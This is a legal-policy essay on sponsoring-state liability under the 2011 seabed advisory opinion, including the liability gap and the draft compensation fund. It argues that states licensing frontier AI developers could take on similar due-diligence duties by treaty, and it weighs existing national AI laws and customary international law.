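### How much the state owes, and alongside whom

The Chamber inferred that the main liability for the contractor's operations rests with the contractor, because the provision in Annex III that makes it liable for damage from its wrongful acts does not mention sponsoring states (paragraph 200). The state's liability exists in parallel because it comes from a separate failure by the state. The two are not jointly liable, so a claimant cannot choose which of them to sue for the whole amount (paragraph 201). If the contractor has paid for all the damage, the state owes nothing (paragraph 202).

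A liable state owes the actual amount of the damage, with no upper limit (paragraphs 193 to 195). The Chamber relied on the customary duty to make full reparation, which goes back to the *Factory at Chorzów* case in the 1920s. It noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with limits on the amount. Sponsoring states, by contrast, pay only if they are at fault, but then without limit. They can still be liable after the exploration phase has ended (paragraph 198).

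Where several states sponsor one contractor, their liability is joint and several unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise (paragraph 192). The claimant may collect the full amount from any one of them. The main exception concerns the certificate that a contractor is financially sound. Only the state that controls the company issues this certificate, so that state is liable for any failure in issuing it (paragraph 191). The Convention does not specify how the sponsors should divide the compensation among themselves.

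It is also uncertain whether a diligent sponsor is liable when its co-sponsor was not diligent. The wording of paragraph 192 is broad enough to make both pay. But the rest of the answer bases liability on each state's own failure, so a court following that reasoning would probably excuse the diligent state.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, a contractor breaks the terms of its contract with the Authority and causes damage that a court values at $900 million. The contractor can pay $100 million, including insurance. Assume that the Authority did not contribute to the damage, the claimant has the right to sue, the contractor pays first and there is no compensation fund. Assume also that the sponsoring states have met their direct obligations and can afford whatever they owe.

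| Situation | Contractor pays | Sponsoring state pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, which was diligent | $100 million | $0 | $800 million |
| One state, whose negligence caused all the damage | $100 million | $800 million | $0 |
| One state, negligent but with no proven causal link | $100 million | $0 | $800 million |
| Two states, each of whose negligence caused all the damage | $100 million | $800 million, from either or both | $0 |

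A diligent state is exempt under Article 139(2), so the claimant bears the remaining $800 million. If the state's negligence caused all the damage, the state is liable for the actual amount of the damage. The Chamber did not explain how to subtract a partial payment by the contractor. The $800 million figure is based on the assumption that the claimant should not be paid twice for the same damage, which fits the rule that a state owes nothing once the contractor has paid in full.

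If the claimant can't prove that a state's negligence caused the damage, the state pays nothing, just as if it had been diligent. It has still broken the Convention, and other states may object under customary law, but that does not compensate anyone for the damage. If two sponsors were negligent, the claimant could collect the whole $800 million from the richer one, which would then have to seek a contribution from the other.

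The calculation is less clear if the state's negligence caused only part of the damage. Suppose proper inspections would have stopped the work early and prevented $300 million of the damage. The state should owe no more than $300 million, but the opinion does not specify which part of the damage the contractor's $100 million covers. If that money goes towards the other $600 million, the state pays $300 million and $500 million stays unpaid. If it goes towards the preventable $300 million, the state pays only $200 million and $600 million stays unpaid.

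On these figures, a government that falls just short of due diligence could owe $800 million, while one that just meets the standard would owe nothing, even though the line between them is vague. A careless government therefore has a strong financial reason to improve, as long as it believes a claimant could prove causation. A government safely above the line has no such reason to do more, even if it could reduce the unpaid amount by requiring the contractor to carry better insurance.

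It is doubtful that the smallest sponsoring states could pay. A debt of $800 million would have been many times Nauru's gross domestic product at the time of the opinion. If a state that poor were negligent, most of the damage would probably go uncompensated even though the state was legally liable.

### The liability gap

The unpaid $800 million is an example of a liability gap. Paragraph 203 describes two ways a gap can arise when the contractor cannot pay in full. Either the state was diligent, or it was negligent but its negligence did not cause the damage. States disagreed in the proceedings about whether the sponsor then has residual liability, meaning a duty to pay whatever the contractor cannot. The opinion does not name the states on either side or give their reasons.

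Nauru's view is clearer, because it had explained why it wanted an opinion. In its *Written Statement* to the Chamber, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) said Nauru appeared to have assumed that it would owe nothing for its company's breaches if it took all necessary and appropriate measures. In its 2010 proposal, Nauru also warned that large potential liabilities could keep developing states out of the Area, although the Convention aims to help them take part.

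There is a reasonable case for residual liability, but it is difficult to reconcile with Article 139(2). The state chose to vouch for the company and could have insisted on better insurance, whereas the people harmed had no say. A state that had to cover any shortfall would also examine a company's finances much more closely before sponsoring it. However, Article 139(2) plainly exempts a state that has taken the right measures. If such a state had to pay anyway, the exemption would be worthless when it matters most, which is when the contractor has run out of money.

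The Chamber rejected residual liability (paragraph 204). It also held that customary law could not fill the gap when a diligent state's contractor causes damage, because the International Law Commission's work on harm from lawful acts had produced no rule making states liable for such harm (paragraph 209). This was probably the right reading of the text the judges had, but it left victims to bear the loss. The judges accepted that the law could still develop, since Article 304 of the Convention leaves room for new liability rules, which states could create through the Authority, a treaty or custom (paragraph 211).

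The Chamber said in paragraph 205 that the Authority might wish to consider setting up a trust fund for damage that neither the contractor nor the state covers. It pointed out that Article 235(3) of the Convention already mentions compensation funds. It did not suggest how large the fund should be or who should pay into it.

### The fund in the Authority's draft rules

Fifteen years later, the fund for commercial mining is still a proposal. The International Seabed Authority's draft text of 19 June 2026, prepared for the Council's July session, would create an Environmental Compensation Fund under regulations 54 to 56. All three regulations are in square brackets, so their wording is still open to negotiation. Wang, Wang and Pan judged in *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area* that the 2025 negotiating text had improved significantly on the Authority's 2019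 draft.

The proposed fund closely follows paragraph 205 of the opinion. It would pay when a contractor has not met its liability in full, the claimant has tried every other way under the regulations to recover from the contractor, and the sponsoring state is not liable under Article 139(2). The fund could pay for reasonable measures to prevent, limit or repair damage to the marine environment. Contractors would finance it through a one-time contribution and an annual levy. The Council could ask for more money, and the fund could accept voluntary contributions.

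The draft leaves much of what would determine the fund's usefulness to later rules, including its minimum size, the standard of proof, the types of damage it would cover and who may claim. Claimants might include states and the Authority itself. One bracketed phrase would require the Authority's Assembly to approve these rules before the Authority approves the first commercial mine. If members delete it, mining could begin before there are rules for making a claim. The draft also doesn't settle whether contractors would have to make their first payment before starting any work under the contract or only before commercial production.

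In the invented example, the fund could cover the $800 million left unpaid when the state was diligent or the claimant could not prove causation. But the fund is unlikely to have that much money if the accident happens when only one or two contractors have paid in.

The draft also seems to leave out some of the people most in need of a fund. If a poor state's negligence caused the damage, that state would be liable under Article 139(2), so the fund would not have to pay the victims even if the state could not. Nauru feared this kind of debt in 2010. The fund also might not cover damage from mining that broke no rules. The contractor's liability under the Convention is for wrongful acts, so there might be no unpaid liability for the fund to cover. Negotiators could solve the first problem by letting the fund pay the victims and then pursue the state for the money.

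The draft also has provisions on insurance and a financial guarantee, which would make it more likely that the contractor can pay. However, draft regulation 51 bis links the size of the guarantee to the cost of closing the mine, which could be very different from the cost of an accident. Governments are also discussing whether a contractor's parent company should accept liability, which could make a large difference if the contractor were a subsidiary with few assets. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin listed this issue as unresolved after the March 2026 session.

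The International Seabed Authority (2026) described "continued progress" on the draft regulations in its annual report for the year to March 2026. Progress on liability has been slower. At the July session, the United Kingdom asked the Council to add liability to its list of outstanding issues. Many members said liability was a key issue that they needed to consider as a whole, including its basis and the kinds of damage it should cover.

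The main disagreement reported in July was over which harm a contractor should be liable for. One regional group wanted to limit liability to harm that contravenes the regulations and standards. Observer organisations wanted "wrongful acts" to include any harm of a type or scale that the Authority had not approved in the mining plan. If a contractor followed every rule but its sediment spread much further than anyone had predicted, it might owe nothing under the regional group's proposal but would be liable under the observers' definition. The observers' approach seems better suited to an industry whose effects are hard to predict, since it would leave less damage for a fund to cover.

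The Council did not settle the matter. Two delegations offered to lead a working group on liability. The Council asked the Authority's secretariat to circulate, by 31 October 2026, a draft roadmap for finishing the regulations. It will next meet from 8 to 19 March 2027.

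## The case for a treaty placing the same duties on states that license AI developers

Governments still disagree about who should pay for damage from seabed mining, but sponsoring states already have a duty to supervise their miners, whether or not anyone brings a claim. A treaty could place the same duty on every state that licenses a frontier AI developer. The licensing state would owe the other parties due diligence in supervising the company, along with a few direct obligations, and would pay for damage only if its own failure to meet these duties caused it.

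No published work appears to apply the 2011 opinion to AI, so the case for such a treaty has to rely on proposals based on other regimes. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) draws on nuclear energy. Both proposals have states regulate developers at home under international standards, and both rely mainly on trade restrictions to make states comply. The seabed model would add a legal duty owed to other states, and a claim for compensation when a state neglects that duty.

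### Why the duties would fall on states

A treaty binds states, but private companies build most frontier AI. Sponsorship solves the same problem on the seabed by relying on each state's power over its own companies. A government has similar power over an AI developer on its territory, since it can inspect the premises, fine the company or withdraw its licence. Belfield expects that regulators worldwide could concentrate on five to ten of the largest developers, because hardly anyone else can afford the chips and electricity for a frontier training run.

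An international inspectorate could in theory supervise AI companies directly, but their home governments would probably refuse. To judge whether a model is safe, inspectors may need to see the algorithms and training methods that rivals most want to copy. For that reason, Trager and colleagues would leave supervision to national regulators. The international body would examine the regulators, so each company's secrets would stay with its home government.

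The duty is also limited enough for a government to accept, since a diligent state would owe nothing even if a licensed model caused a disaster. Governments would be much less willing to promise to cover all the damage. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), relatively few scholars want states to fully underwrite AI compensation schemes, except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

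The best argument for giving every licensing state the same duties is that governments compete. A developer that spends three months testing a model can lose customers to one that skips the tests. National law solves this problem among companies in one country, but Trager and colleagues warn that competition between countries could then lead to a "race to the bottom" in regulation. A regulator could more easily require three months of testing if foreign regulators had to require something similar. How readily developers would move to a lenient state is disputed.

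### How certifying a state would work

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms or projects. It would first agree on standards with national regulators. A state that wanted a certificate would write those standards into its own law and set up a regulator. Assessors would check both the law and the state's capacity to enforce it. The model for this check is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that uses eleven defined outcomes to assess how effectively countries fight money laundering, and puts weak performers on public lists.

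The standards could require each state to license models, companies and data centres. Developers would need a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation; the proposal gives 10²⁴ calculations as an example. Companies that train large models would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too, and their operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

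The thresholds would need frequent revision. Belfield wrote a year later that 10²⁶ calculations had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. By his estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so it would have needed a licence under the earlier example but fallen below the later threshold.

A small country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while its own courts and officials imposed any penalties. This would have served Nauru better than its plan to rely on supervisors hired by the company, because an international monitor would be more credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company and doubted that people would trust a sign saying the building's owner had inspected the lift. They also cite a precedent from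 aviation. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

Free or cheap monitoring of this kind would also make it hard for a government that declined it to plead lack of expertise. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea accepted that the duty of precaution may be stricter for developed states, depending on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to each (paragraphs 161 and 162). An AI treaty could hardly make the same allowance, because a model licensed by a poor state can do as much harm abroad as one licensed by a rich state.

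Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. A clever option in the proposal is to make these trade laws a condition of certification. Governments usually have to decide to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each hopes that another will do it. With the penalties already in national law, governments would have to organise to avoid imposing them.

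The import ban looks much harder to enforce than the chip controls. If engineers at a car company wrote some of its software with an uncertified model, a customs officer would have no obvious way to find out. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and that export rules would have to evolve. Belfield relies on chips alone. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had found that the state complied with its safeguards. He estimates that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, and he argues that stockpiling them is difficult because each generation is soon out of date. He acknowledges that his scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computation.

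Outsiders can already grade how countries oversee AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out tiers for national oversight of AI agents, and a country reaches the top two only if it has taken regulatory action as well as made rules. This is close to the Chamber's requirement that states both pass laws and enforce them. But the index's section on cross-border cooperation and enforcement relies on public searches, and a certifying body would need to know things that governments do not publish, such as how many technical staff a regulator has and how it handled the last warning it received.

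### What the seabed duties would add to a certificate

Certification and the seabed liability rule would make up for each other's main weaknesses. Certification would check a state's law first, whereas the Authority can sign a mining contract before the sponsoring state has its law in place. But under certification alone, a state that lost its certificate would lose trade, while a foreign hospital whose systems had failed would receive no money. Under the seabed rule, the hospital's government could claim compensation if it could prove that the licensing state's negligence caused the damage.

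This is also why the combined scheme would need a treaty. Trager and colleagues point out that their certification scheme would not, since states would comply for the sake of trade, and several of the bodies they cite began without a treaty. States might be willing to join such a scheme long before they accepted liability to each other.

A treaty would have to specify what a certificate proves. Suppose a state passes its assessment in January, and in June its regulator ignores three reports that a licensed model is helping users to break into power stations. If the certificate were a complete defence, the state would owe nothing for ignoring those reports. It would be better to treat the certificate as evidence that the state's laws are adequate, and to leave open whether officials enforced them in a given case. That would follow the Chamber's reasoning, which requires states to be vigilant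 as well as to legislate.

The rest of the sponsorship system has fairly close counterparts in AI licensing, though none is exact.

| On the seabed | Under an AI treaty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Developer | The contractor also needs a contract with the Authority |
| Certificate of sponsorship | Licence to train or release a model | The licence itself permits the work |
| The Authority's rules | International safety standard | No agreed standard exists yet |
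| Environmental impact assessment | Risk assessment before training | A model's abilities may emerge only after training |
| Guarantee that the contractor can obey emergency orders | Proof that the developer can halt a model | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Recourse in national courts | Recourse in national courts | AI victims are more likely to live in other countries |

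For the risk assessment, Belfield suggests that a developer submit a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear power plant must. The case would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security measures and its plans for testing. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Because developers can predict a new model's abilities only roughly, Belfield also wants evaluations during and after training.

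The emergency guarantee is probably the most useful direct obligation to copy. Regulators could require an AI developer to show in advance that it can cut off access to a model or stop a training run within hours. This would work for a model that runs on the company's own servers but not for one published for anyone to download, so regulators would have to be much stricter before allowing such a release.

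Belfield describes hardware that could help, such as chips that need regular signed approval from an outside party and slow down or stop without it, or that start a large training run only after several parties agree. Engineers are still developing these features, which would not stop a stolen copy of a model from running on ordinary chips.

National courts would also need some reform. Trager and colleagues warn that in the United States, claimants may struggle even to establish the right to sue over many potential AI harms. To meet the seabed standard, a state would have to ensure that its courts could hear such claims, and the treaty should specify that this includes claims from foreigners.

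### National AI laws against the Chamber's test

No government has yet accepted such treaty duties, but the Chamber's test can be applied to existing laws. Under that test, a state needs "reasonably appropriate" laws and officials who enforce them.

The test allows different approaches to regulation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions as they stood in mid-August 2026. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, the United Kingdom relies on existing regulators for each sector, and Japan and Singapore rely heavily on coordination and guidance for industry. The Chamber would probably accept a single statute or several, since it left the choice of measures to each state. Guidance alone would not be enough, because paragraph 218 requires legislation. The British approach is harder to judge, because a health regulator may have strong powers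 over a hospital that uses a model but none over the company that trained it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to meeting the test. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, requiring developers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper the Act is backed by real supervision, but the powers are too new for anyone to know how vigilantly the Commission will use them.

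However, the Act does not require developers to get permission before a large training run, and it mainly regulates models on the European market, many of which come from companies that train them elsewhere. For these companies, the Act is more like the import condition in the certification proposal than like sponsorship. It also excludes systems whose only purpose is military, defence or national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exclusions across its sample, and Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. The seabed system does not exempt state projects.

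California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to state officials. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. These duties are enforceable, so they go further than a private agreement. But the developer writes the framework, and the Act does not require officials to approve it or test the model. California would struggle to show that it had been vigilant itself if it knew about a model's dangers only from the developer's reports.

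New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Chamber's test, a law not yet in force would not help a state whose licensed developer caused damage today. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. The party to a treaty, however, would be the United States as a whole. It could cite these laws among its own measures, but would have to show that together they covered every frontier developer in the country.

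China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require more before release. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, which is closer to a licence than anything in the American state laws. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, not models that a company keeps to itself or offers only to users abroad, and an international duty would most need to protect foreign victims.

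The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would clearly fail the test. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit reported that month that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Chamber rejected even a binding contract as a substitute for law. The accord is public, which a sponsorship agreement need not be, but it is otherwise weaker than Nauru's draft, which would have bound the company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* excludes voluntary industry commitments from its count of governance measures because the companies making them have no mandate to govern.

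The accord's contents could still be useful. If Congress made the auditors compulsory and gave an agency the power to act on their findings, the accord's promises would become legislation and administrative measures. The United States would then be writing existing promises into law more than devising new rules.

### The objection that AI is built at home

A critic could reply that the seabed is a special case. The Area belongs to mankind, so no state has a right to mine it alone, and a state that wants access has to accept the conditions. An AI developer works on national territory under national law. Its government can already permit this work and would gain no territory or resource by signing a treaty. The critic could therefore consider strict duties fair as a condition of mining the seabed but intrusive when applied to a domestic industry.

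The history of the Chamber's standard weakens this objection. The judges took due diligence largely from law about activities inside a state's own borders. *Pulp Mills*, for instance, concerned mills that Uruguay had authorised on its own bank of the river, and the Chamber had to extend such law to the Area. Supervising AI developers at home would be closer to the original cases than supervising seabed miners is. Most victims of a cross-border AI accident would also be in places under another state's jurisdiction, and the International Law Commission wrote its articles on prevention to protect such places.

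These precedents concern pollution and other environmental harm, so it is debatable whether they already oblige states to supervise AI developers. The case for a treaty holds either way, because states can agree to a duty that customary international law does not impose.

The objection is stronger as a point about bargaining power. The Authority can refuse a contract, and a miner who wants secure rights under the Convention has nowhere else to apply. No international body can keep a developer out of its own country's data centres. The nearest substitute is control over the supply of chips. Belfield notes that the companies at the key points of the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group could run his agreement. But those governments would control access in their own interests, whereas the Authority acts for mankind and each of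 its members has a vote in the Assembly. He expects critics to call the arrangement an unfair division between states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not.

States outside that group would want something in return. The Convention reserves mining sites for developing countries, and the Chamber added that these countries should receive the assistance they need, including training (paragraph 163). An AI treaty would have no such sites to offer. Belfield's proposed agency would promote access to frontier AI as well as police it, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. This could mean help with skills and computing infrastructure. The treaty would also have to state that each party owes its duties to all the others. A state with no loss of its own might claim on behalf of the seabed because the seabed is a common heritage, but AI models do not have that status.

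### The objection that there is no rulebook

The lack of an agreed rulebook is the more serious problem. A sponsoring state enforces rules that the Authority wrote, whereas an AI treaty would require a state to ensure compliance when there are no agreed rules. A government could pass a weak law, enforce it carefully and claim to have been diligent.

Due diligence requires a state to respond to plausible risks even where no regulation covers them. The standard can also become stricter without a new treaty, as it did when the Chamber read "best environmental practices" into the older nodules regulations. A court hearing an AI claim could similarly ask what competent regulators were doing when the state issued its licence.

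Belfield expected common practice to develop from the bottom up. If the government institutes that test AI models agreed on how to evaluate a particular danger, and each country then put the method into its own rules, the result would in effect be an international standard. He pointed to a network of such institutes and to similar computing thresholds in several countries' rules. But a standard that rests on national practice can weaken when a country changes its rules. President Trump revoked one of Belfield's examples, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025.

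A court ruling on AI licensing would also have fewer agreed rules to draw on than the Chamber had. When the Chamber updated the nodules regulations, it could use newer rules from the same organisation. An AI court would have to choose among European, American and Chinese rules, none of which the other governments had accepted. It could recognise an extreme failure, such as licensing a model with no risk assessment, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a state should have required one safety test instead of another. Disputes between reasonably careful governments would often depend on that kind of decision.

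Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Trager and colleagues give the example of an advance that makes training ten times more efficient. A threshold based on computation would then be too high, but the state that knew this might not want to tell the others, because doing so would reveal the advance to competitors. They suggest copying the IAEA, where a few senior people receive national intelligence in confidential briefings. The AI organisation could also consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reason, though they accept that other governments would find this less persuasive.

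They would agree on the organisation's structure first, within six months of a summit, and develop the standards separately. A treaty could follow that order if its text set out a few duties that a judge could check without settling a scientific dispute. Each state might have to require a risk assessment before any training run above a threshold, give a regulator the power to halt a model, make developers report serious incidents and open its courts to foreign claimants. Technical standards could go into an annex that the international body updates.

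Governments might sign the treaty and never finish the annex, much as seabed negotiators have left liability for commercial mining unsettled. An AI treaty could guard against this by adapting the proposal to hold back the first commercial mine until the compensation fund has its rules. It could bar states from licensing models above a higher threshold until the annex was in force. Governments and developers that wanted those licences would then have a reason to finish it.

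## The view that general international law already binds states

Governments would have less need of a new treaty if customary international law already required them to supervise AI developers. The main argument that it does relies on the no-harm rule, under which a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. A second argument is that governments' duty to protect people from deadly dangers, which comes from the right to life, also requires them to regulate a technology that might kill people. Together the two arguments make a good case that states owe some duty over AI, but they are much less help in working out what the duty requires or where anyone could enforce it.

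### The duty not to let one's territory harm others

The rule is older than environmental law. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which destroyed dozens of Union merchant ships. The United States blamed the British government for letting the ships leave. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million. A claim over a licensed AI model could look similar, since a private product would have done damage abroad after officials at home failed to act. But the arbitrators applied rules that the two governments had written into a treaty in 1871. Britain denied that those rules had been law when the ships sailed and accepted them only for the arbitration.

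In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland in Washington State. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. They held Canada responsible for the conduct of a company it did not own, though Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

The ICJ stated the rule more broadly in *Corfu Channel*. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The Court could not establish who laid the mines, but it found that Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them. Albania had given no warning, so the Court held it liable. The rule's main limit is that it forbids a state only from *knowingly* allowing the harm. After AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, a government could hardly plead ignorance of the general danger,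 but a claimant might still have to show that the government knew, or should have known, about the particular model.

*Pulp Mills* applied this rule to environmental harm. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by not informing the two countries' river commission in time, but that Argentina had not proved any breach of the duties to protect the river. It awarded no compensation. A state harmed by a foreign AI model could get a similar result, because it is easier to prove that a government failed to share information than that it supervised poorly.

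Due diligence is also conventionally understood as part of particular duties, as Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) explains in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*. The International Law Commission considered due diligence while drafting its articles on state responsibility, but the final articles contain no provision on it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that it could become a general rule for deciding when states are responsible for private conduct, but this is a proposal for the future. Anyone who claims that states must already supervise AI developers has to identify the existing duty that requires it, and the no-harm rule is the best candidate.

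### What courts have added since 2011

In April 2015 the full Tribunal applied the Chamber's reasoning to fishing. A fisheries commission of seven West African states had asked what obligations a flag state (the state where a ship is registered) has when its ships fish illegally in the commission members' waters. The Tribunal held that the flag state has a "responsibility to ensure" that its ships obey the rules, which is a duty of due diligence. It accepted that registering a ship is not entirely comparable to sponsoring a miner, but it applied the Chamber's explanation of the duty in full. It also held that a flag state must investigate when it receives a report of illegal fishing by one of its ships.

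This ruling is useful for the comparison with AI because fishing is an ordinary business and the fish were not the common heritage of mankind. The Chamber's standard therefore does not depend on the special status of the seabed. But the Tribunal was interpreting the Convention on the Law of the Sea and agreements made under it, so the ruling does not show that custom imposes the same duty on every state.

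The Tribunal's next opinion, in May 2024, concerned greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. The summary published by the Tribunal (ITLOS) says that due diligence here is "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. The Tribunal applied the Chamber's sliding standard to emissions from whole economies, where no single company causes the harm. The law firm Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties* notes that the standard is objective, so a government cannot declare its own efforts sufficient, and that the Tribunal acknowledged how hard it is to establish causation. The Tribunal confined itself to the duties themselves, as EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* records, and did not say what follows from a breach. The 2011 opinion remains the more detailed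 ruling on who pays for damage.

The ICJ took the largest step in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, which based the duty to prevent significant environmental harm on custom as well as treaties. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from a United Nations information centre, stresses that the duty therefore also applies to states outside the main climate agreements. The Court applied this no-harm rule to climate change even though some states had argued that it could not cover a problem so global and cumulative.

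Several parts of the opinion would help someone arguing that states must supervise AI developers. The Court agreed with the Chamber that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 294). It included in its analysis the conduct of private companies within a state's jurisdiction or effective control (paragraph 95). Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) concludes that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. The Court also listed granting licences to explore for fossil fuels among the conduct that could be unlawful. After this, a government could hardly argue that issuing a licence leaves all the responsibility with the company.

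The Court also departed from the 2011 opinion in its treatment of poorer states. The Chamber had left out a state's economic level, but the ICJ called a state's capabilities "a key factor" (paragraph 290), though it added that limited means cannot justify a general exemption (paragraph 292). For AI, this would raise the standard for the countries that host the largest developers, since they have the money and the experts, but lower it for a small state that a developer might move to.

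On who may bring a claim, the Chamber suggested only that any party to the Convention might do so for damage to the Area. The ICJ was firmer about climate duties, finding that states owe them to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*.

None of these opinions binds states, but *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Cheigh, 2024) describes advisory opinions as authoritative statements of the law that help states comply. Other judges already use these opinions. The August 2026 update of the textbook supplement *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) covers court decisions that discuss the two climate opinions and a third from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

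### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest argument that existing law already requires states to regulate AI, on the ground that AI might cause human extinction. It cites the 2011 opinion when discussing precaution, but does not use the opinion's rules on sponsorship or liability. The argument starts from scientists' disagreement about whether the threat exists at all, which is the kind of uncertainty governments developed precaution to handle.

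Proponents of this view first claim that precaution is a general principle of international law and applies beyond environmental protection. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization agreement that lets members adopt provisional health measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. They also argue that environmental law has always aimed to protect human life, so extending the principle to AI would fit that purpose.

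Some of the authorities they cite count against the first claim. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that, in general international law, precaution applied only to the environment. The Chamber saw only a trend towards custom, and the ICJ in 2025 treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules (paragraph 161). The first claim is therefore stronger than the evidence for it, but the argument needs only a weaker one. If states already have a duty to prevent a certain kind of harm, precaution can guide how they carry it out without being a separate rule.

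Druzin and colleagues also claim that precaution requires states to act. They attribute a weaker reading to the jurist James Crawford, that precaution merely justifies a state that chooses to regulate. Paragraph 131 of the 2011 opinion supports the stronger reading, at least for a state that already owes due diligence. Druzin and colleagues also find it logical to make developers prove that their products are safe, with states refusing to authorise an AI product until they fully understand its potential adverse effects. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ declined to read one into the river treaty in *Pulp Mills*. Taken literally, the requirement of full understanding would prevent the release of almost any frontier model, because nobody fully understands what such models can do.

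Critics of AI regulation object that its costs are certain while the danger is speculative. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution who nevertheless accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to the policy objection, but it gives less support to the legal argument, because Sunstein was describing how regulators should reason, not what international law requires of them.

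The last part of the argument relies on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and regional treaties, which require a state to protect people even from dangers that private companies create. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, stated in 2019 that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. These requirements are close to what the Chamber expected of a sponsoring state, and they would be easy to apply to an AI developer.

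The precedents are less helpful when the danger itself is in dispute. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the danger was well documented, because an expert report had warned officials of a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul nearly two years before one killed 39 people. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the Human Rights Committee considered whether rising seas threatened the lives of Torres Strait Islanders over the next 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues fairly cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. But the Committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to address a danger from AI that might arise in ten years.

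The human rights argument therefore seems stronger for smaller disasters than for extinction. If tests show that a model can break into hospital networks, deaths are reasonably foreseeable, and a state would struggle to justify having no law or regulator for that risk. The argument would not cover a model that only emptied bank accounts, since nobody's life would be at risk, though the no-harm rule might cover it.

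### Whether the rule reaches software

Many of the post-1945 cases in which courts developed the no-harm rule concern pollution or fishing, and the ICJ's 2025 opinion repeatedly described the duty as one to prevent harm to the environment. A state could accept these rulings and still deny that it owes anyone a duty of care over software. The best reply is to cite the *Alabama* and *Corfu Channel* cases, which concerned warships and naval mines. But they support a narrower duty, because they involved specific dangers that a government knew about or should have noticed. The duties a licensing scheme would depend on most, to assess risks in advance and to act on uncertain science, come mainly from environmental cases.

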